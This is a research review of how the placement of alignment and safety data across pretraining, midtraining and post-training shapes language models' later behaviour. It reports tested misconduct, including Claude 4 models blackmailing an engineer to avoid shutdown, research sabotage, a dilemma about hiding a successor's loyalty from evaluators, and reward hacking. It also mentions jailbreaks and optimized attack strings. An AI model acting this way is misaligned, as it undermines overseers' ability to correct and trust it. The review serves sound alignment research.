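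Another of their tests, which is closer to ordinary text, included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and even this signal disappeared after mixed training. A model pretrained on shuffled data therefore probably keeps no record of when individual documents appeared, but it might carry a trace of a subject that appeared only in midtraining. Nobody has yet tested this in a model trained from scratch.

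### Whether later learning gets harder

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a lack of normal experience does lasting damage. A cataract in infancy, for example, can leave a person with poor sight even after surgeons remove it. In 2019, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred images before switching to sharp ones, and if the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered. Training on upside-down images did no lasting harm, because those images still contained the fine detail the networks needed to learn.

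Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, suggest that timing effects in language models may resemble these critical periods. The direct evidence is mixed. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one language and then another. They reported that the models showed no critical period, unlike people, who usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood and keep their first even if they stop hearing it.

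Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a gradual loss of plasticity during pretraining. Their measure concerns the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge. Such a layer computes a weighted sum of many stored vectors. If pᵢ is the average share of the weight that goes to vector i, the knowledge entropy of the layer is

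H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A layer that used four vectors equally would have an entropy of 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one of them got 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the entropy would be 0.94.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained them further on biomedical abstracts containing invented facts, which they adapted from those of Chang and colleagues. Later checkpoints learned the facts less well and lost more of their general abilities. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining had the best overall results.

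Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Increasing the activity of the least-used half of the vectors in the finished model was a better test. It improved both learning and retention, but not to the level of the halfway checkpoint.

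Chang and colleagues had found no such decline in the same family of models. This may be partly because they continued with ordinary pretraining data and measured the immediate gain from each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the subject matter and measured what remained at the end. A late checkpoint may learn a new fact as easily as an early one but adapt less well to a change in its data. Kim and colleagues also trained all the checkpoints at the same learning rate, usually 4 × 10⁻⁴, which was a larger increase for checkpoints whose rate had already decayed. They saw the same pattern at other rates, including 10⁻⁴, so this increase may not explain all of the decline.

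### Early exposure and later fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the way a model first learns something affects how well it retains it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a target such as music or instruction following, and then fine-tuned them on something else to induce forgetting. For some models, they also included part of the target data in pretraining. Most of the models had 135 million parameters, and runs with one billion gave similar results.

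In one experiment, they post-trained every model on music until it stopped improving. At that point, how much of the music a model had seen during pretraining made almost no difference to its loss on music. But after they fine-tuned the models on chemistry, those that had seen more of the music during pretraining had a lower loss on music. Models that perform equally well after post-training can therefore differ in how much of that performance they keep after later fine-tuning.

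The early-exposure models had seen the music data more often in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model saw each music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving examples into pretraining raised the loss on music right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. They conclude that dividing the data between the two stages is best. They measured only loss, and they didn't test whether the result holds when the later training is reinforcement learning.

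To explain these results, they analyse a network with two linear layers, in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, w₁w₂. Suppose that only the target data use a certain feature, that its correct strength is β, and that the target data make up a share α of training. A gradient step changes the first weight by

Δw₁ = ηαβw₂ − ηαw₁w₂²

and the second weight in the same way. If both weights are zero, neither can change. If they start small and equal, they grow by a factor of about 1 + ηαβ per step. With α at 1%, growth takes about 100 times as many steps as with pure target data, but pretraining is long enough to provide them.

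According to the theory, a model without early exposure never develops this feature and can fit the target only by distorting features it also uses for other text. Later fine-tuning overwrites those shared features but would leave a specialized feature intact. The theory describes an extreme case, because few weights in a real network are exactly zero, so post-training could build some specialized features too.

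Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, using a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens. They mixed a specialist dataset of 300 million tokens, on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, into the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the final loss on the specialist text by 0.8% to 2.0%. The model also lost less of its general knowledge during fine-tuning.

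Spacing out the repetitions seems to be a large part of the reason. When the model was fine-tuned only on the specialist text, its loss on held-out specialist text began to rise after about five passes. A model pretrained on about 33 passes of the music data, scattered among web text, still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one training on that data for the first time. Mixing general text into fine-tuning helped but did not close the gap.

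Baek and colleagues advise developers to introduce specialist data as early as possible, but their results with the smallest datasets don't support this. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing it in from the start. They attribute the poor results of early mixing to excessive repetition. But they tried both a 1% share of the last 20 billion tokens and a 0.1% share of all 200 billion, and each makes about seven passes over the data. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation, and recency may have helped the late version.

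### How recency and lasting early effects can both occur

In both studies, the "early" data were mixed into the general text of pretraining rather than confined to its start, and were compared with data saved for a separate block at the end. The results therefore support mixing as much as starting early. In one model, though, Wei and colleagues confined their text to the first quarter of pretraining, and the model did not retain it.

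A model with two parameters, s and p, shows how a recently learned skill can be easily lost. Suppose the correct output on a task is 1 and the model outputs s + p, where other tasks also use s but only this task uses p. One model learned the task late and has s = 1 and p = 0. Another learned it gradually among other data and has s = 0.4 and p = 0.6. Both give the correct answer, but if later training moves s to 0, the first model outputs 0 while the second still outputs 0.6.

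Weight decay can explain why such protection might survive fine-tuning but not the rest of a long pretraining run. With λ = 0.1, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ shrinks an unused parameter by about 0.5%. In the earlier 100,000-step example with a constant learning rate, a parameter that the model stopped using after the first tenth of the run would shrink to about 7% of its value. Features that the model keeps using on later text, such as the circuits for recalling facts, don't fade this way because training keeps renewing them.

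The choice of test thus partly determines whether late or early data appear to matter more. Testing at the end of training whether a model can recite a passage or recall a rare fact favours recent data. Fine-tuning the model on something else before testing it favours whatever it learned in a form that the new data don't disturb. Minder and colleagues report a comparable split for safety data, where late exposure is enough to make a model resist jailbreaks but not to change which values it prioritises.

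## What happens when alignment data are added early or late

Three studies from 2026 added alignment data (text intended to improve a model's conduct) at different points in pretraining. They are the most direct evidence on whether data order shapes a model's dispositions. But changing when the data appeared usually also changed how much of it the model saw or the learning rate at that point.

### Documents about well-behaved AI in three places

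In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether portrayals of AI in pretraining text affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

Their test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a high-stakes situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The score is the percentage of misaligned choices, so guessing would give 50%.

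For each of 2,671 of these questions, the team generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action. Most resemble articles, papers or lecture transcripts, though some are fiction. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas.

The team put the documents in one of three places:

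- **Throughout.** The documents made up about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens in total.
- **Midtraining only.** The model saw 0.5 billion tokens of them, spread through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining.
- **Final.** After ordinary midtraining, the model trained on one billion more tokens, half of them alignment documents and half replayed midtraining data.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

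| Alignment documents | Amount | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 5.5B tokens | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5B tokens | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Final | 0.5B tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Before post-training, adding the alignment documents later gave better scores. Post-training improved the model without alignment documents but made the other three worse, by 4 points for "throughout", 18 for "midtraining only" and 14 for "final". Tice and colleagues attribute these declines to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. The questions without matching documents gave the same ranking both before and after post-training.

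### Separating position from dose and learning rate

The "throughout" and "final" models ended only 2 points apart, although one had seen eleven times as many alignment documents as the other. The gap almost disappeared when the models were told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, with scores of 9.3% and 9.4%. Tice and colleagues also trained a parallel set of models on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Among these, the "final" model did better without a system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%, where lower is better) but worse with each of the three system prompts tested.

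The comparison between "midtraining only" and "final" is much cleaner, because both models trained on the same amount of the same documents. They also had the same learning rate schedule, which rose to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and fell along a cosine curve to zero. Midtraining took about 11,920 steps with 1% alignment documents, and the final continuation took about 238 steps with 50%. Both come to

11,920 × 0.01 ≈ 238 × 0.5 ≈ 119

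steps' worth of alignment data, at the same average learning rate. The sum R, which multiplies the learning rate at each step by the data's share of the batch, is therefore almost identical for the two models.

With dose and learning rate matched, the "final" model made fewer misaligned choices both before and after post-training, which is fairly good evidence that placement mattered. But its documents were also fifty times more concentrated, so the difference could be due to concentration as well as timing. Putting the same billion tokens, half of them synthetic, at the start of midtraining would separate the two effects.

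The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models got the same 0.5 billion tokens in midtraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding documents earlier. The 5 billion extra tokens in pretraining brought no benefit at first (the models scored 9.2% and 6.0%), but after post-training the "throughout" model was 11 points better. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern with music data.

The advantage after post-training may still come from training on more documents rather than from starting earlier. But more documents did not always help. During midtraining, the models usually reached their final misalignment rate early, which suggests that a fraction of the documents would have been enough to produce the scores measured before post-training. Extra documents could still make the behaviour more durable, and that effect can't be distinguished in these runs from a benefit of seeing the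 documents early.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) draws opposite expectations from this uncertainty. It describes training an already pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about compassion. It suggests that adding the documents late may amplify their effect but also, citing Tice and colleagues, that the results may understate what the documents could do if mixed into all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues' scores before post-training support the first expectation, and some of their scores after post-training support the second.

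### When the documents describe misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment with documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action, using the same placements and amounts.

| Misalignment documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Final | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Documents added late again had the largest effect before post-training, and much of the damage remained after it. But the difference between "midtraining only" and "final" almost disappeared, so the apparent benefit of a final concentrated block did not extend to bad examples.

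The model trained throughout on synthetic documents about misaligned AI ended up better than the model trained on none, and it was also better on the questions without matching documents (19.0% against 29.2%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear representation of bad behaviour gives post-training something definite to suppress. They cite earlier work in which exposure to toxic text during pretraining made toxicity easier to remove.

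If that is right, the same documents can make a model better or worse depending on when they appear in training. But this model's results were already odd before post-training. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents had not changed. The team found no obvious mistake in the set-up to explain the drop.

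Chance is another possible explanation, because each condition had only one training run. The model without synthetic documents came from a pretraining run for an earlier project, and the late-placement models started from the same checkpoint. The "throughout" models had to be pretrained separately, with the data in a new order. Every comparison between early and late documents therefore also compares two shuffles.

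Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs. They cite studies in which models trained with different seeds turned out alike, but those studies did not test choices like these. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* show variation across eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs.

Some of the gap between the model without synthetic documents and the others may also reflect how well they handled the two-choice format. The model without these documents had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. The team presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%.

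The change in disposition also seems to have been narrow. The models barely differed on a questionnaire about broad personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences on traits such as narcissism. The team also tried midtraining on stories about kind and loyal AI characters, but these reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. The team thinks the main reason may be that the dilemma documents resemble the test.

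### Starting safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied refusals of harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data began, each model trained only on text that a classifier had judged safe.

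The safety data came from harmful web pages. The team had a language model rewrite some of them to keep the facts but explain the dangers, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one set of runs, they also inserted a special warning token at random places in harmful text, so that the model being trained learned to predict it in harmful passages.

This warning token allows a second way of generating text. Ordinary sampling picks each next token at random from the ten most likely. The safety-aware method, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half in which the model gives the warning token the highest probability. The remaining candidates should be safer, provided that the model can recognize harm in its own text.

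The best starting point depended on which method the team used:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimized attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The last row concerns strings of text that an algorithm designs for each model to make that model comply with harmful requests. Timing had its clearest effects after the fine-tuning on mathematics, which contained no safety examples.

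In the January 2026 version of their paper, Sam and colleagues concluded that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. In the February version, they conclude that the best timing depends on the setting, and that training on ordinary safe text before the intervention may help when the model generates text in the usual way. They suggest that a model needs some general understanding of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety.

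Ordinary sampling tests a model's disposition better than SafeBeam does, because it shows what the model itself tends to write. SafeBeam does part of the refusing, so the model mainly has to recognize harmful text. Linear probes support this distinction, since they separated safe from harmful text best in models trained with warning tokens from the start. A model can therefore be better at recognizing harmful text without being the least likely to produce it.

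Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, because once safety data were introduced, they stayed in the mix until the end of training. Starting at 0% meant training with safety data in the mix for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter beyond the amount, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest.

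That argument would be stronger with repeated training runs. A medium amount could be best wherever it is placed, or one model could have come out safer by chance. The error bands on the attack results cover five seeds, but the appendix describes averaging over five samples, so these appear to be seeds for sampling text from one trained model.

Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of training, including the final stretch of the learning rate schedule. This removes one difference between the models, but it also means that the experiment can't isolate the effect of early safety data. Testing whether that effect lasts would require a model that saw safety data only in the first 20% of its training.

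### The same reflections, spread out or saved for the end

Minder and colleagues came closest to holding the amount of data fixed. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then commented on about 10% of the pretraining documents in the first person, as someone who holds those values. These comments average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half benign.

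The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, where they were inserted in the documents they comment on. Another was first trained on them in midtraining, when the team reintroduced all the annotated documents but computed the loss only on the reflections, so both models learned to predict the same text in total. A third model was trained on the reflections in both stages, and two others were trained without them.

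The team then fine-tuned every model on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the style of the reflections. They tested which of four actions a model preferred when only one followed the constitution, and how often it chose a risky action in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted.

Spreading the reflections through pretraining worked best on these tests of values. Models trained this way scored about 14 points higher on the harder constitution questions, and 19 points higher on the dilemmas, than models given the reflections only in midtraining. Adding them that late made almost no difference to either score. The models trained on reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

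Against jailbreaks, however, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, adding reflections late worked at least as well as adding them throughout. Minder and colleagues tentatively attribute this to recency. Raising the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from zero to 5% also made jailbreaks much less successful, but barely affected the constitution and dilemma scores.

The advantage on values was hardly visible before fine-tuning. The model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution questions, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The gap on the dilemmas grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points, but only when the fine-tuning answers matched the style of the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this binding, meaning that pretraining gives the model a character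 with certain values and fine-tuning connects that character to the assistant.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) recommends intervening in the earliest stages of pretraining. It bases this on two findings: directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits form very early, and directions from a base model still steer its post-trained versions. These findings show that the model can represent the traits early, but which of them the assistant displays by default could still depend on later data.

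### Whether timing explains the difference

The amount of reflection text was equal, but the learning rate differed. Under the team's warmup-stable-decay schedule, it averaged about 95% of the peak for reflections spread throughout training and about half the peak for those in midtraining. Considering learning rate alone, the late reflections were at a disadvantage.

Too little training probably doesn't explain why the late reflections failed to change the model's values. Each annotated document took up a whole sequence, with padding after it, so midtraining took about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. This brought the late model's total to around 302,000 steps, compared with 254,000 for the other model. The padding also left fewer scored tokens in each batch, so each reflection had more influence on its update.

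The way the loss was computed is a more serious confound. In one of the smaller experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had reflections in its training data from the start, but no loss was computed on the harmful documents around them. It did little better on the constitution questions than a model trained without reflections, so learning a document and its reflection together seems to matter. In the late condition, the model had learned the documents earlier and learned only the reflections in midtraining. The problem could be this separation rather than the late timing.

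Although the team included reflections from the start, most of their direct contribution came from the later part of the run. With the team's peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 0.1, AdamW halves an unused contribution about every 35,000 steps. By the end of the run, an update from the first step has less than 1% of its original weight, while the last 30% of training accounts for about 72% of the total. However, the model may keep using and renewing what it learned early.

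One result suggests that the effect of late data depends on what came before. Before fine-tuning, the same midtraining stage lowered the rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in a model that had already seen reflections, but had little effect on a model that had not. The first model saw every reflection twice, so its better final score could come from the extra exposure, but simply adding up the exposures doesn't explain why the late stage worked on one model and not the other.

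The evidence for the benefits of early exposure also varies with model size and the kind of risk. At 1.7 billion parameters, early exposure beat late reflections by only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but they compared only two sizes, with one run per condition at each. Among the larger models, the ordinary model did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction, which matters because accepting correction is a common aim of alignment training. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training seeds.

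### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, models with alignment data somewhere in pretraining usually behaved better after the same post-training than models without any. Late data also helped in each study. A final billion tokens changed the choices made by Tice and colleagues' models, safety data added from 60% of the way through the run reduced harmful answers, and late reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks.

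Late data changed models' choices in moral dilemmas in *Alignment Pretraining* but not in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. This may be because the text in the first study addressed the test more directly. Its documents described AI systems facing the same kinds of choice, while the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply their values to unfamiliar situations. Late training may be enough to teach particular conduct but not general values. Testing both kinds of text in the same model would show whether the difference in text explains the results.

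Scores before post-training were a poor guide to the best time to add alignment data. In one study, base models scored best when the documents were added latest. In another, adding reflections throughout pretraining showed almost no benefit before fine-tuning. Both rankings changed after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues found the same problem with reasoning data.

In these experiments, every model that saw alignment data early kept seeing them until the end of pretraining, so the results are better evidence for repeated exposure than for a formative period. Wei and colleagues confined some passages to the first quarter of training. Values might last better than those passages did, but nobody has run the equivalent test for values.

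### An experiment that varies only position

A better test would use the same alignment documents in every model and change only when they appear. For example, four 500-billion-token runs could each include 2.5 billion tokens of these documents, one in the first fifth of training, one in the middle fifth, one in the last fifth and one spread evenly throughout. Another run would include none. The developers would otherwise shuffle the data and compute the loss the same way in every run.

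The learning rate would need a special schedule that gives every step the same AdamW weight. If the learning rate at step t is

ηₜ = 1 / (λ(t + k))

then step i enters with a weight of 1/(i + k), and the later steps multiply it by (i + k)/(T + k). Every step ends with the same weight, 1/(T + k). With a starting rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, k is 50,000, and over 254,000 steps the rate would fall to about a sixth of its starting value. Forgetting and changes in what the model can learn would remain, but these are effects of position that the experiment should measure.

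If there is so much alignment data that every placement produces the maximum effect, position will appear unimportant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount of training from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in a fixed, late position, using three existing models. Plotting the effect against the amount of data in this way would help researchers choose an amount at which the effect is clear but can still grow or shrink.

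Four seeds for each of the five conditions would require 20 runs. Minder and colleagues report 6,300 GPU-hours for a 3-billion-parameter model, so pretraining all 20 would take about 126,000 GPU-hours. At $1.75 an hour, the price Tice and colleagues assume, this would cost about $220,000, roughly as much as six of Tice and colleagues' models. Smaller models would be much cheaper, but the effect on moral dilemmas was weak at the smaller size.

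The researchers would test every model before and after at least two kinds of post-training, using both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If results differed no more between the four placements than between random seeds, the order of the data would not matter, only the total amount. If documents in the last fifth of training had the largest effect, recency would be the better explanation. If there were a formative period, documents confined to the first fifth would still improve behavior after post-training, and by more than the same documents placed in the middle.

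## Whether dispositions set before post-training survive it

Tice and colleagues found that post-training, the last large block of data in the order, reduced the effects of their alignment documents but did not remove them. If recency were all that mattered, post-training would erase any dispositions a model had picked up earlier, and the order of the pretraining data would have little effect on the finished assistant.

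*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives post-training a smaller role. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the assistant. If so, the assistant's behaviour in situations that post-training never covered should depend heavily on the pretraining text.

### Reversion to pretrained behaviour

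Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model that handled a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude 4's harmlessness training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without the tools an agent uses. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining, many of them probably from science fiction. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

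Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that reversion to pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity, is a general property of language models. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models given the most examples in the first round scored best after that round but worst after the second. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a return to pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

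Ji and colleagues also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers generated by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229). They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been more predictable.

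Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data together. If further fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to dataset i by Δᵢ, and nᵢ is the size of that dataset, then for pretraining data p and alignment data a

nₚ Δₚ ≈ nₐ Δₐ

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theory pools the datasets, so the order of training doesn't affect this result. Under the theory, the fit to the alignment data is fragile because that dataset is small, and it would be just as fragile if the model had trained on that data first. If the theory is right, developers could make dispositions last longer by adding alignment data at any stage.

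### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

Earlier training could also survive by changing what a model learns from post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* quotes and partly reproduces their results. In a simple version, midtraining documents connect a preference for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to favour cream cheese without giving a reason, and the experiment tests whether the model also favours affordable or American things in general.

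A more serious version used tests like the blackmail scenario. Its midtraining documents discussed a specification of how an assistant should behave, which developers often write. Fine-tuning on examples that followed the specification lowered the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 48%. The same fine-tuning lowered it to 5% when the model trained on the documents first. In the newer Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone achieved most of the reduction, lowering the rate from 54% to 14%, compared with 7% when the documents came first. The stress-test team got similar figures when it measured the released models again, although the documents' advantage in Qwen3 shrank to about 3 points.

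Documents might improve a model directly, without affecting what it learns from fine-tuning. To separate the two, the stress-test team repeated the cream-cheese experiment on six models and calculated

T(documents, fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the trait. The result is positive only if the documents and the fine-tuning do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.199) but almost none for America (0.010), while for Llama the effect was 0.160 for America and slightly negative for affordability. The documents often changed the models' attitudes on their own, so this experiment is better evidence that midtraining has an effect than that it redirects later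 training.

Kutasov and colleagues found large effects in Anthropic's models. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The comparison model had no document stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much neutral documents would have changed the rate.

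O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining to limit the harm from bad fine-tuning data. They taught a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that a new token marks a context in which AIs may misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% without the midtraining, and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41%. A similar prompt without the midtraining did not help.

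This is fairly strong evidence that earlier documents can affect how a model generalizes from later data that encourages bad behaviour. However, the method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The midtraining also worked less well than simply putting an instruction to give harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a related method failed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring, as compatible with good behaviour. It still became misaligned more broadly when it later learned to reward hack. The model had already been through post-training, so these documents came later in training than those of O'Brien and colleagues.

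### The ship-dispatch test

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines what happens when a small part of the fine-tuning data contradicts the midtraining. Its main task is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk could follow either of two motives:

- **Charter.** A crew must have enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, with three further rules for breaking ties. Price plays no part.
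- **Coin.** The voyage goes to the crew with the lowest total price, which leaves the most profit.

The team midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks who follow one motive or the other. The documents came to 190 million tokens, counting four passes over the same text, and were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. The team midtrained a control model on ordinary data alone. After a short stage of instruction tuning, it fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same crew. It then tested the models on assignments for which the motives lead to different crews.

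The Charter-midtrained model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the Coin-midtrained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control followed the Charter 37% of the time. The earlier documents therefore determined how each model generalized from identical fine-tuning data.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the motives conflict and the answer follows the motive opposed to the midtraining. The table shows how often models followed the Charter before and after the team swapped in examples that favour profit.

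| Model and amount of midtraining | Charter documents, no conflict | Charter documents, 164 conflicting | Control, no conflict | Control, 164 conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M tokens | 65% | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M tokens | 75% | 5% | 43% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M tokens | 90% | 13% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1B tokens | 89% | 17% | – | – |

In every model, the conflicting examples removed most or all of the advantage over the control. Five times as much midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's score after those examples only from 13% to 17%.

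In conversation, the 13% model was almost indistinguishable from the 90% model, so a developer who only interviewed them would not have noticed the difference. It answered questions about the Charter's rules equally well, and recited the rules about as often when asked how it would choose a crew. On general questions, its answers favoured following rules over making money at a similar rate. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder inconsistency of this kind in their models, which, after training on the constitution, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

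Midtraining on profit survived better. With 164 examples favouring the Charter, the Coin-midtrained GLM-4.5-Air still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and followed the Charter in 38%, compared with 77% for the control. The control already chose the cheapest crew more often before any conflict, so the asymmetry may partly come from the model returning to a preference from pretraining. Adding up prices is also simpler than applying seven rules. The smaller Gemma models, however, showed little of this resistance.

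The stress-test team also added contrary examples to its reproduction of *Model Spec Midtraining*, and the earlier documents kept more of their effect there. With no contrary examples, Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment rate of 6% with midtraining and 44% without it. When 2% of the examples showed bad behaviour, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, so the gap narrowed only from 38 to 34 points. With 20% contrary examples, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, the same as with no alignment training.

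One reason for the difference could be that the rest of the fine-tuning data demonstrated good behaviour directly, whereas in the dispatch task the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. Real post-training data probably fall between the two, with many direct examples of some behaviours and none of others.

The dispatch task is artificial, and its invented rules have little connection to the values a model learns from ordinary text. Most conditions had only one training run. The instruction tuning used a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and included no reinforcement learning, so these models had a much weaker assistant character than a commercial model has. More thorough post-training might strengthen the midtrained motive or suppress it. The team also notes that frontier developers may have better methods than the public ones it copied. Anthropic has used its document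 training on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues don't give the full recipe.

### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, and midtraining is appealing largely because it might teach what the demonstrations leave out. To test this, the stress-test team used midtraining documents that covered all seven of the Charter's rules. This time, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, but none depended on two of the rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers.

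On assignments that depended on the two rules that were not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air chose the correct crew 53% of the time with Charter midtraining and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The midtrained models and their controls all learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly.

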